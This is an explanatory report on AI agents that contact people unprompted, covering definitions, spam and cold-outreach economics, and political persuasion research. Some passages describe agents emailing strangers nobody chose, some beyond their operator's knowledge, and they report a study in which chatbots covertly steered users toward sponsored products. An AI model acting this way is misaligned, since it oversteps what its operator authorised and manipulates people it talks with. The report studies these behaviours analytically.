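# Risks of AI agents that initiate contact with people unprompted

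## What counts as contact started by an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that uses a large language model to pursue a goal and can take actions such as searching the web, writing an email or placing a phone call. Most agents act when a person asks them to, but a growing number also start conversations. Political campaigns use them to text voters, companies use them to phone customers, and some assistants and companion apps message their users unprompted. A few agents have emailed strangers whom no person had chosen.

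Agent-initiated contact is a message or call that an AI system starts and that the recipient did not ask for at that time. The system has to send the opening message, though the idea may have come from a person. Contact still counts if the recipient agreed to receive messages in general. For example, someone who signed up last year to hear from a shop has not asked for today's offer. The definition includes both welcome messages, such as an alert that a flight now leaves two hours early, and unwelcome ones, such as scams.

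Researchers who build assistants mostly use the word "proactive" instead, and they use it loosely. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that it covers both simple reminders and systems that anticipate what a user wants and act on it. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, propose a stricter test. Under this test, a step is proactive only if the system introduced something its instructions did not entail, could have stayed silent, chose the step based on its beliefs about the user and the consequences, and aimed at least partly at a benefit that the user endorses or shares. If a campaign tells an agent to text 50,000 voters, the agent is not proactive in this sense because the campaign chose the step, but the voters still receive agent-initiated contact.

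### Four questions for classifying a case

Either the operator or the agent may decide to make contact. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its goals, may name the recipients and the message. Or the operator may set only a goal, and the agent decides to write to somebody while planning how to meet it. ("Decides" here implies nothing about a mind.) Many cases fall in between. One is AI Village, which the software developer Simon Willison describes as an experiment that gives agents a computer, a group chat and a loose goal. In December 2025 the goal was random acts of kindness, and the agents chose to send thank-you emails to programmers. But the operator had also told them to confirm that people appreciated each act, according to AI Digest (2025), and that is hard to do without writing to anyone.

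The recipient usually cannot tell from the message whether an agent decided to make contact or a person used software to do it. *When the Senders Are Machines* (Kgomo) describes a sales email from an agent that left its recipient unsure which had happened. The sender's statements also need careful reading. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that after agents on the platform iLands emailed strangers to offer paid work, its founder said a review had found no "human orchestration". But people had set up those agents, on a platform whose purpose is to let agents earn money.

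An AI agent may contact its own user or a stranger. A user can change a setting or delete the app, but a stranger can do neither and may not know who runs the agent. However, a user's own agent may have months of private details to draw on when it writes, while an agent writing to a stranger is limited to what it can find or buy.

The purpose of a message is usually a sale, a vote, a donation, fraud, goodwill, or engagement (getting a user to come back to a product). A message can have more than one purpose, and UK marketing guidance has a workable rule for such cases. According to *Key concepts for direct marketing using electronic mail*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, a message that gives only administrative information is not marketing, but it becomes marketing if the sender adds something promotional. By the same reasoning, an email that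 praises a programmer's work for three paragraphs and then offers a $20 report is a sales email.

Contact varies in what the recipient agreed to beforehand. They may have requested one particular message, ticked a box at sign-up, agreed to nothing, or refused outright. Much of the law on unwanted contact depends on this agreement. A lack of agreement can be easy to overlook when a message is well targeted, but Kgomo distinguishes relevance from invitation, since an observation may be relevant to the recipient even if nobody invited the contact.

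### Three situations

Most cases fall into one of three situations, which differ in who made the decision and whom the agent contacts.

In one type of case, an operator tells an agent to contact strangers. For example, a roofing firm might give an agent a list of 4,000 homeowners and tell it to phone each of them and offer an inspection. Political texting is also this type when the agent sends the first text. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a congressional candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but whose team uses chatbots to text voters.

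An agent pursuing an open-ended goal may also decide to contact strangers. Suppose a parent tells an agent to raise $2,000 for a school library without saying how. The agent looks up sixty local authors' email addresses and writes to each asking for money. The parent may learn of this only when an author complains. Real instances are similar. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an email whose sender described itself as an agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10.

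In the remaining situation, an assistant or companion messages its own user first. For example, a language-practice companion that a user last opened on Sunday writes to her on Wednesday evening to ask how her job interview went.

| Invented case | Who decided | Recipient | Purpose | Agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofing firm's agent phones homeowners | Operator | Strangers | Sale | No |
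| Library fundraiser's agent emails authors | Agent, under the operator's goal | Strangers | Donation | No |
| Companion asks about the interview | Agent, within a feature the operator built | Own user | Engagement, perhaps goodwill | In general terms, at sign-up |

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) breaks systems like the companion into recurring operations: judging whether the current state warrants stepping in, fetching relevant facts about the user, and producing the message. Tang and colleagues add a rule for the judgement. The agent compares the value of the best message it has permission to send with the value of silence, and it speaks only if the message is worth more. Silence includes the option of speaking later, so a message can be helpful and still not be worth sending now. The result depends heavily on what the designer counts as value. Tang and colleagues subtract the harm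 from interruption and lost privacy, and they warn against automatically treating engagement as something to maximise. An operator who rewards the agent each time the user reopens the app makes it more likely to send a message, whether or not the user wants one.

### Two hard cases

The Republican strategist Eric Wilson says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that in American campaigns, a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and an AI system handles the replies once the voter engages. On the definition above, that contact is not agent-initiated, because a person opened it. If the voter stops replying and the AI system writes again a week later on its own schedule, the new message does count. An opening text that a person drafted once also counts if an agent chooses the recipients and sends it.

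A rule proposed by the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, draws the line elsewhere, based on the direction of the call. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would apply the term "AI-generated call" to outbound calls and texts in which software generates the voice or the words, but not to AI systems that answer incoming calls. Under that wording, a human caller who says hello and hands over to a synthetic voice has made an AI-generated call. The mixed case, in which a human opens and an AI takes over, is useful for forecasting wherever the line falls. It provides little evidence about how people respond to an opening message that an agent wrote, but once the voter replies, the conversation is like any other with an AI system.

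The other hard case is a user who agreed to reminders in spring and has forgotten by autumn. Whether a reminder is agent-initiated depends on what "asked for it at that time" means. The ICO's *Electronic and telephone marketing* draws a useful distinction for marketing email. If a customer asks for a summer brochure, the email that delivers it is solicited, but a later email about a new offer is unsolicited, even if the customer has opted in to marketing. Reminders are not marketing, but the same distinction applies. If the user typed an instruction to remind her on 3 October to renew her passport, she asked for that message at that time, so it is not agent-initiated contact, even if it surprises her. Tang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a timer set by the user, because her rule fixed the trigger and the system decided nothing. If she instead ticked a box for "helpful reminders"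 and the assistant chooses the subject and time, every reminder is agent-initiated contact with prior agreement.

The fact that she forgot doesn't change either classification, but it does make the old agreement weaker evidence of what she wants today. Tang and colleagues deal with this by keeping permission in a separate record, which has an expiry date and changes only when the user verifiably grants, alters or withdraws consent. The agent may guess from her behaviour that she likes the reminders, but it may not record that guess as permission.

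### What older automated contact could not do

A robocall plays a recording to whoever picks up, and bulk email sends one text to a whole list, perhaps with the first name filled in. An agent can reply, at any hour. The head of one texting company told NPR that its bots reply within 30 seconds in any language. An agent can also write each message using what it has found out about the recipient, and follow up based on the last exchange. In the library example, the agent also drew up the list of people to contact, which a person did in older campaigns.

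These abilities make it harder to distinguish spam from personal messages. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, so the test is consent and quantity, not content. Kgomo points out that a recipient cannot tell from one tailored message how many others were sent. A tailored message also takes longer to dismiss. A recipient can delete an irrelevant pitch after half a sentence, but may stop to think about a plausible criticism of their own work.

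Contacting people through an AI agent costs the sender little. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran political conversations with a chatbot for about $0.05 each in computing, or $3.68 each including the advertising used to recruit participants. An agent that emails or texts people directly can avoid most of that expense. Unwanted contact also takes recipients' time and annoys them, and the sender does not pay for this.

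### From contact to effect

A message changes someone's mind or behaviour in three steps: the person is contacted, responds, and is changed by the conversation. Chen and colleagues use a version of this model from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. They observe that most research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance, among people the researchers have already recruited.

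The response rate is the share of people contacted who reply or otherwise engage. The conversation effect is the average change among people who have the conversation. The effect per person contacted is the average change across everyone contacted, including those who ignore the message.

Take an invented campaign that texts 10,000 people. Five per cent reply, which makes 500 conversations. Among those 500, the conversation raises support for the candidate by 4 percentage points (a percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 44% is 4 points). That is 20 extra supporters. Spread over everyone contacted, the effect is 0.2 points:

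effect per person contacted = response rate × conversation effect = 0.05 × 4 points = 0.2 points

The formula assumes that the text has no effect on the 9,500 people who stay silent, but the text may annoy them. If it lowers their support by an average of only 0.3 percentage points, the campaign loses about 28 supporters while gaining 20.

Response rates can be misleading in such a calculation. Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells AI texting, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond, and that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts this year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both statements can be true, because one person may receive many texts and a reply of "stop" is a response but hardly a conversation. A forecaster who multiplied 2.5 million by 10% would overestimate the number of conversations about tenfold.

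Researchers measure the links with two kinds of randomised study. In a survey experiment, the researcher assigns recruited and usually paid participants to see a message or hold a conversation. This isolates the conversation effect but removes the chance to ignore the sender. In a field experiment, which takes place in ordinary life, the researcher contacts a random part of a list, leaves the rest alone, and compares the two full groups, including people who didn't reply. This gives the effect per person contacted. Comparing repliers with non-repliers would be misleading, because people who answer a campaign's texts differ from those who don't before any conversation starts.

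Field experiments need very large groups to detect small effects. With 10,000 people in each group and support near 40%, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 0.7 points, more than three times the 0.2-point effect in the example. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, by the usual statistical standard, the campaign would need roughly 940,000 people in each group. A field experiment that finds "no effect" may therefore have been too small to detect a real one.

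Studies also report results in different units. When the outcome is a rating, researchers often divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If ratings of a candidate on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a conversation that raises the average by 5 scale points (not percentage points) has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. In their first survey experiment, which used a 2024 model to argue for immigrants' access to lower college fees, Chen and colleagues found a shift of 0.36 on a five-point scale that averaged three questions. The share of people who supported the lower fees rose by about 13 percentage points straight after the conversation, and the rise was about 5 points some weeks later.

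The same researchers ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a chat with a bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If each conversation had the lasting 5-point effect found in the survey experiment, the average effect per person who saw the advertisement was about 0.04 points. This may be an overestimate, since the transcripts suggested that paid survey participants were easier to engage or persuade than people who came from Meta. Estimates of how much to discount a survey result are largely guesswork. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's measured effect would survive if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%, so a 5-point effect could shrink to anywhere between 0.05 and 3 points.

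## Estimating responses and costs from commercial outreach

Companies have sold to strangers by letter, phone and email for decades, and they measure the results in sales. Their records give forecasters base rates for how often people respond to unsolicited messages. The records leave out the time that uninterested people spend on these messages, so forecasters have to estimate it separately.

### One sale per 12 million emails

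In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. Instead of starting their own spam campaign, they infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of computers that criminals control through malicious software). Storm's sending machines got their message templates and address lists through relay machines. The researchers ran eight infected relays and changed the templates passing through them so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Recipients got spam that Storm would have sent them anyway, and the copied sites counted visitors without collecting names or card numbers.

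Over 26 days, the researchers tracked 347,590,389 emails advertising an online pharmacy. Recipients' mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them. The site received 10,522 visits from people, and 28 visitors reached the purchase page, which the researchers counted as a sale. The rate was one sale per 12.4 million emails, and the 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. With so few sales, the true rate could easily be a third lower or 45% higher.

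Recipients' lack of interest explains only part of the low sales per message. Mail servers rejected about three quarters of the messages, and spam filters caught most of the rest at the large providers. At the study's Gmail test accounts, about one message in 15,000 reached the inbox. An AI agent that writes a new message each time and sends it from an ordinary account may get past filters more often, because there is less repeated wording to detect. Its sales per message sent would then be higher even if recipients were no more interested.

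A campaign makes money when the sales rate multiplied by the profit per sale exceeds the cost of sending one more message. Storm's pharmacy spam earned about $7.86 per million emails, and the pharmacy would probably have kept half. Spammers for hire charged just under $80 per million, so a seller who hired them would have lost money unless they cut their price to a twentieth. Kanich and colleagues suggest that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, partly because it used the same address lists as the emails that spread Storm's software. The owners already controlled the machines, so another million emails cost them almost nothing. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network, which implies that the whole campaign would bring in around $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously, or $1.75 million after the pharmacy's share.

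Letters needed a far higher response rate than spam to cover their costs. Mailing a thousand letters cost $250 to $1,000, and the direct mail industry's own association reported that 2.15% of recipients responded, so each response cost about $12 or more. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their spam response rate to other campaigns. But in any campaign, the less it costs to send a message, the fewer people need to respond to cover that cost.

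### Response rates for calls, personal email and texts

*Has Cold Calling Gone Cold?* (2012), a study that Baylor University's Keller Center ran with the estate agency Keller Williams, is the closest thing to independent data on cold calls. In November 2011, 50 estate agents made 6,264 calls to random numbers. People answered 28% of the calls, and the agents obtained 19 appointments and 11 referrals, or one appointment or referral per 209 calls. The true rate is probably lower, because only 50 of the 160 agents recruited finished the seven hours of calling, and agents tended to continue when their calls were going well.

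Keller Center estimates that each success took the caller 7.5 hours, assuming five minutes for an answered call and one minute for any other. On the same assumption, the 59 people who answered spent a total of almost five hours on the phone. A human caller always spends at least as much time as the people called, which limits how many calls a firm will pay for. An AI caller removes that limit, but the calls still take up the same amount of time for the people who answer.

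The best figures for cold email come from a field experiment on discrimination. In *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) sent 80,000 pitches from the founders of 50 invented start-ups to more than 28,000 investors. They received replies to 6.5% of the emails and interested replies to 4.3%, and the best tenth of the pitches had a 14% reply rate. Most cold senders should expect fewer replies, because investors read pitches for a living. Even the interested replies usually just asked for more information. However, many rejections came from a poor match, such as the wrong industry or region, and an agent could avoid some of these by researching each investor.

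Independent figures for unsolicited marketing texts are hard to find. The response rates that texting companies advertise often describe customers who signed up, and these companies have a reason to choose flattering numbers. The rate that the political texting firm gave NPR, roughly one conversation per hundred texts, is a sensible ceiling for sales texts to strangers.

| Outreach | What counted as success | Contacts per success |
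|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam, 2008 | Reaching the purchase page | 12.4 million |
| Estate agents' cold calls, 2011 | Appointment or referral | 209 |
| Direct mail, 2007 (industry figure) | Any response | 47 |
| Start-up pitches to investors, 2018 | Interested reply | 24 |

These rates differ by a factor of about 500,000, because the senders wrote to different people and asked for different things. The request alone can make a large difference. When Storm's emails offered a free electronic postcard instead of pills, about 8% of the site's visitors ran the file, while 0.3% of pharmacy visitors tried to buy. A forecaster should start from the case with the most similar audience and request. For an AI agent that emails strangers a researched sales pitch, a reply rate between 0.1% and 2% seems plausible, but that range is a judgement, since none of these senders was an AI agent.

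### What persuasion adds once someone is shopping

Once someone replies to a message, an AI system can sell to them effectively in conversation. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to each choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, which they expected to receive. Most did not know that the software had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Someone choosing at random would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

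The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a search page or to one of several versions of a chatbot. On the search page, which listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that also showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, the share rose to 61.2%. The increase therefore came from the persuasion, not the chat format. The result was similar across five leading models of early 2026.

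Only 22.3% of participants in the version with open persuasion said they had perceived any bias. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning at the start reduced the share who chose a sponsored book only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to hide its persuasion made it less effective, with 40.7% choosing a sponsored book, but also made the persuasion harder to detect.

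Like other survey experiments, this one measures only people who are already in a conversation. They were also choosing a book, and the task gave them no option to leave without one. Suppose an agent wrote to strangers and 1% started a conversation. Even if persuasion moved those people by the full 39-point difference between the search page and the persuasive chatbot, the effect would be 0.39 points per person contacted. That calculation also assumes that the people who replied already wanted a book.

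After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the search page and any chatbot. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created real conviction, because people valued the books it had steered them towards as much as others valued their own choices. But it also means that persuasion changed which book people chose without making them more willing to give up a dollar for it. This result is more useful for forecasting cold sales than the study's more prominent ones, because an unsolicited sales message usually has to create a purchase that would not otherwise have happened. The experiment found no evidence that the chatbot could do that.

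The chatbot also controlled how participants saw the competing books. The tactics most closely associated with its success were adding caveats about those books and describing them flatly. The models chose their own tactics, so this is only a correlation. An agent emailing a stranger about one product has less opportunity to use these tactics, but a shopping assistant that messages its own user has plenty.

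### The cost to people who do not respond

The attention cost of unwanted contact is the time recipients lose and the annoyance they feel. Economists call this an externality because the sender does not pay it. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, including spending on defences. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $1 for every $100 that other people lost.

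Most of Rao and Reiley's $20 billion estimate of the annual cost of spam is the value of the time people spend deleting it. According to Stop Junk Mail (2012), a campaign blog that disputes the estimate, they assumed that 1.2% of 90 billion daily spam messages got past filters and that each took five seconds to delete. That comes to about 394 billion messages and 547.5 million hours a year, worth just under $14 billion at $25 an hour. Anti-spam measures account for the remaining $6.5 billion or so.

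The five seconds and the $25 are both open to doubt. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference calls this step "a little rubbery". Few people would have earned money in the five seconds they spent deleting an email. But the conclusion holds at much lower figures. If deleting a message takes two seconds, the total falls to about $12 billion and the ratio to 60 to 1. If the time is worth nothing, spending on anti-spam measures is still more than 30 times the spammers' revenue. The estimate also leaves out annoyance, which is hard to price.

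### One million AI-written messages

The same method works for an AI agent's campaign. Suppose a firm makes $200 on each sale, and its agent writes to one million people. Research, writing and delivery cost 1 cent per message, or $10,000 in total. If every message reaches an inbox, one recipient in a thousand responds, and a tenth of those buy, the campaign produces 1,000 responses and 100 sales. The sales earn $20,000, so the firm gains $10,000 after outreach costs.

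If each of the million recipients takes five seconds to recognise the message as unwanted, they lose 1,389 hours in total, and the few who respond barely affect this figure. At Rao and Reiley's $25 an hour, that time is worth about $34,700, or 3.5 times the firm's gain. The ratio is far below 100 to 1 mainly because the example uses a rate of one sale per 10,000 messages, which is vastly higher than Storm's. The example also leaves out spending on filters.

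Tailoring messages may double the response rate, but it may also raise the recognition time, in this example from 5 to 15 seconds, because a tailored message takes longer to dismiss.

| Scenario | Responses | Firm's gain | Recipients' hours | Value of their time | Recipients' cost per $1 of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | $10,000 | 1,389 | $34,700 | $3.47 |
| Response rate doubles | 2,000 | $30,000 | 1,389 | $34,700 | $1.16 |
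| Recognition takes 15 seconds | 1,000 | $10,000 | 4,167 | $104,200 | $10.42 |
| Both changes | 2,000 | $30,000 | 4,167 | $104,200 | $3.47 |

Doubling the response rate triples the firm's gain, because the cost of sending stays the same. If recipients also take three times as long to recognize the messages, the ratio of their losses to the firm's gain doesn't change, but they lose three times as much and the firm has a much stronger reason to send another million messages. The two changes are likely to occur together, because the same personal details cause both.

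The example understates the benefits of outreach, because some buyers are glad to have heard from the firm. If each of the 100 buyers in the starting case is $50 better off, the benefits rise from $10,000 to $15,000, still less than half the cost to recipients. If time is valued at $12.50 an hour, that cost falls to about $17,400, which is close to the benefits. The wage and the number of seconds therefore deserve as much scrutiny as the response rate.

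For each message, the firm spends 1 cent and can expect to earn 2 cents, while the recipient loses about 3.5 cents' worth of time. The firm breaks even when 0.05% of people respond. If it also had to pay for recipients' time, it would need a response rate of 0.22% to break even, and it would not send these messages. A charge per message might roughly make it pay for that time.

### Whether better targeting reduces unwanted messages

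Sellers of AI outreach can argue that an agent that can identify interested people will leave everyone else alone, and this can happen. Suppose the firm's agent sorts its million names and finds 100,000 good prospects, who would provide 800 of the 1,000 responses. A message to a good prospect earns an average of 16 cents, while a message to one of the other 900,000 people earns less than half a cent. Since each message costs 1 cent, the firm makes more by writing only to the good prospects and not contacting the other 900,000.

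If the cost per message then falls to a tenth of a cent, writing to the other 900,000 becomes profitable, and the firm contacts everyone again. Better targeting reduces the number of messages only while each message costs enough that writing to poor prospects loses money, and AI lowers that cost while also improving targeting.

Targeting also attracts new senders. A small firm with the same costs and profit per sale might have a product that interests few people, so that only 0.02% of a general list would respond. At 1 cent a message it would lose money, so it sends nothing. If an agent can find 50,000 people who respond at a rate of 0.3%, each message earns 6 cents, and the firm starts writing to them. Eighteen such firms would send 900,000 messages, as many as the first firm saved. *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, a theoretical paper, describes how the receiver's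 attention becomes the scarce resource as sending gets cheaper, even when senders choose their recipients. Raising the cost of sending would shift the work of screening to senders, who already know what their messages contain.

It is also unclear how well agents can identify interested people. Forrester's *Agentic Prospecting*, an opinion piece from a market research firm, argues that website visits and job advertisements show activity at a company but rarely show an intention to buy. An agent that treats this activity as a sign of intent will write to many people who don't want to buy. The piece gives no data, and it concerns large companies, where several people share the purchasing decision and internal politics affect it. Likely buyers may be easier to identify for a consumer product that people buy after a clear event, such as a house move.

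Targeting may reduce unwanted messages from a single sender with a fixed product and a real cost per message, but the total across all senders is more likely to rise.

### How overuse lowers a channel's value

The worked example uses a fixed response rate, but people respond less to a channel when it fills with unwanted messages. Anderson and de Palma model this in *Information Congestion*. In their model, recipients decide how much attention to give a channel based on the average benefit of its messages, and each sender considers only its own profit, ignoring how its message affects that average.

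Suppose a writer gets ten emails a week from strangers, two of them worth reading, and she opens them all. AI tools then raise the number to fifty, with four worth reading. The number of good messages has doubled, but their share has dropped from 20% to 8%, so she stops opening email from strangers, including the four good messages. Anderson and de Palma show that a higher cost of sending can help, because it may improve the average message enough for people to examine more messages.

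In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) reports a sharp increase in promotional emails that look as if someone told an AI system to find 500 people and write to each. The emails link the sender's project to obscure parts of the recipient's own work. Sloan complains that they make it harder for sincere people to write to strangers about what they have made. The report covers only one person's inbox, and Sloan infers the use of AI from the emails' style.

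Job applications provide better evidence of how recipients adjust. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines Freelancer, an online marketplace for contract work, after workers began using a tool that helps them write cover letters. The tool made polished, tailored letters easier to write, so a good letter revealed less about its sender. Employers gave the letters less weight within the six months of the study, but the study found no evidence of a change in overall hiring or wages. The paper suggests that the damage could be greater in markets where employers have fewer other credible signals.

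The comparison with cold outreach is imperfect because employers on Freelancer had asked for applications. Freelancer also limits how many applications a worker can submit, while cold emails have no such limit, and their recipients may know nothing else about the sender. These last two differences suggest that tailored sales messages would lose their value faster than cover letters did. If tailoring doubles a sender's response rate in a pilot this year, part of that gain will probably disappear once competitors use the same tools, while recipients will still spend time on the additional messages.

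## Estimating what political contact by people achieves

Political campaigns have long contacted strangers at the door, by phone and by post, and researchers have tested this contact in hundreds of field experiments. The results give a baseline for judging any AI campaign. They depend heavily on whether the campaign is trying to change who people vote for, whether they vote at all, or what they think about an issue.

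### Changing votes in general elections

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) analysed 40 existing field experiments on how campaign contact and advertising affect Americans' choice of candidate. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, door-to-door canvassing, leaflets, and television and online advertisements. Contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) from −0.29 to 0.55 points. The best guess is that contact wins over about one voter in 800, or one in 175 at the upper end of the interval. Kalla and Broockman treat this average effect as zero. Where they could, they measured the effect on people the campaign reached, so the effect per person it tried to contact would be even smaller.

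The interval is narrow mainly because of one large mail experiment. The evidence on personal contact is much weaker. Eight earlier studies of canvassing and calls close to an election found an average effect of −2 points, but the true effect could be anywhere from about −5 to +1.

To fill this gap, Kalla and Broockman ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organisation affiliated with the AFL-CIO union federation. In the experiments, the organisation recruited voters for online surveys that did not mention canvassing. Canvassers then visited them with either the campaign's message or an unrelated one. The researchers compared the two groups' later survey answers, including only people who had come to the door.

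Experiments measured in the last two months of the 2016 campaign found an average effect of about −0.25 points, give or take 2 points. When Kalla and Broockman combined their new studies with the older ones, they estimated the average effect of personal contact at 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. An average effect of one point is therefore possible, but five points is not plausible.

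Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, and turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016. Kalla and Broockman instead point to party labels and competing messages. By the end of a general election campaign, most voters have heard the arguments they care about, and few hold views that would lead them to abandon their party.

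Their results for ballot measures, where no party label appears beside the choice, support this explanation. Contact changed those votes by an average of 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The estimate for primaries was 4.5 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4, so that evidence is weaker.

### When campaigns did change votes

Contact sometimes works months before a general election, but the effect fades. Kalla and Broockman found four studies, two of them their own, that measured this fading directly.

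| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 points | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor's race | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington State special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. The television effect disappeared within a week. Early contact can also fail to have even a brief effect. Canvassing in Ohio in early June did not change support in the Senate race. Survey experiments on persuasion usually resemble the first column, because researchers run them outside active campaigns and measure the result immediately. Forecasting votes on election day requires the other two columns.

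The other exception involves a candidate with unusually unpopular positions and a campaign that spends heavily on finding persuadable voters. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view. Many did not know that their Republican senator was not consistently pro-choice. The letter told them this and moved their votes by 3.9 points (interval 1.2 to 6.6). Campaigns can rarely repeat this because most voters don't answer surveys.

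Working America used experiments to choose which voters to canvass. In North Carolina, its canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters responded well and white voters badly, which the organisation had not predicted, so it removed many white voters from its lists. It also changed its targeting in Ohio after an early experiment, and later found an effect of about 2.8 points in the presidential race.

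In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a brief for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman credit this kind of targeting with an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. They are more cautious in their research article, where they warn that all of these exceptions could be flukes. The follow-up studies in Ohio and North Carolina tracked changes over time without randomising who was canvassed. The figures show what the best targeting might achieve, and would be far too high as an estimate for an ordinary campaign.

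### Raising turnout

A campaign gains more by persuading someone to switch sides than by getting a supporter to the polls, because the switch also takes a vote from its opponent. But there is much stronger evidence that contact raises turnout than that it changes whom people vote for.

Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, reanalysed 240 American field experiments on turnout. They separated national elections (midterm and presidential) from local elections, primaries and other contests that attract less attention. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

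| Channel | Effect measured among | Other elections | National elections | Extra votes per 10,000 people contacted, national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door canvassing | People reached | 4.58 (2.97 to 6.18) | 3.05 (1.20 to 4.90) | 61 |
| Live calls by volunteers | People reached | 3.62 (1.51 to 5.74) | 2.28 (1.12 to 3.43) | 23 |
| Live calls by paid callers | People reached | 1.66 (0.89 to 2.43) | 0.74 (0.31 to 1.17) | 7 |
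| Recorded calls | Everyone contacted | 0.58 (0.08 to 1.09) | 0.00 (−0.33 to 0.33) | 0 |
| Texts from an unfamiliar sender | Everyone contacted | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.79) | 0.22 (0.05 to 0.39) | 22 |
| Ordinary mail | Everyone contacted | 0.46 (0.26 to 0.66) | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.43) | 28 |
| Mail using social pressure | Everyone contacted | 2.45 (1.67 to 3.23) | 1.38 (0.31 to 2.45) | 138 |

The last column assumes that canvassers reach 20% of the people on their list and callers reach 10%, the rates in an example from Mann and Haenschen's supplementary tables (2024). A canvass therefore produces 0.20 × 3.05 = 0.61 points per person on the list. In a national election, this adjustment lowers the estimate for canvassing from 14 times as effective as texting to less than three times, and volunteer calls do no better than texts.

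The estimate for recorded calls in national elections depends on only two experiments, and the estimate for texts from unfamiliar senders depends on only four. Mann and Haenschen added newer American experiments and got a texting estimate of 0.25 points for national elections, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.32, so that figure is fairly secure. Texts from organisations that recipients had agreed to hear from had an estimated effect of 0.68 points, but the interval just includes zero.

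The phone estimates are probably too high for today, because professional call centres reached 36% of people in 1997 and 6% in 2018. Unpublished experiments may also bias the averages, though nobody knows in which direction. The results may not hold outside the United States. *Is door-to-door canvassing effective in Europe?*, which covered six countries, found different effects there, with considerable uncertainty.

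### Why personal contact does better

In an early experiment by the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green, callers and canvassers gave people the same information, but only the canvassers' visits affected turnout. A summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs and collects randomised studies, suggests that a visit may make the information more memorable, make people feel more connected to the electoral system, or better convince them that the request is urgent. The experiment did not test these explanations.

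The quality of the conversation also seems to matter. In national elections, volunteers' calls had about three times the effect of paid callers' calls, although both groups spoke to voters live. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups worked on different campaigns and called different people. Mann and Haenschen note that pushing a phone bank to reach more people often makes the calls worse. A recorded call allows no conversation, so it may work only as a reminder that an election is coming.

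But impersonal messages can also work well. Social-pressure letters, which typically remind people that whether they vote is a public record, raised turnout more per person contacted than any other channel. Because these letters require no conversation and can all use the same text, an AI campaign could copy them more easily than it could copy a good canvasser. However, Mann and Haenschen report concerns that the tactic may cause a backlash against the sender.

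### Whether tiny effects can decide close races

An average effect near zero can still matter in a close race. In a hypothetical congressional race, a candidate would lose by 500 votes without further contact, but the campaign contacts 200,000 voters in the last two months. If Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of 0.13 percentage points applied to all of them, 260 people would switch to the candidate. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would shift by 520 votes and the candidate would win by 20.

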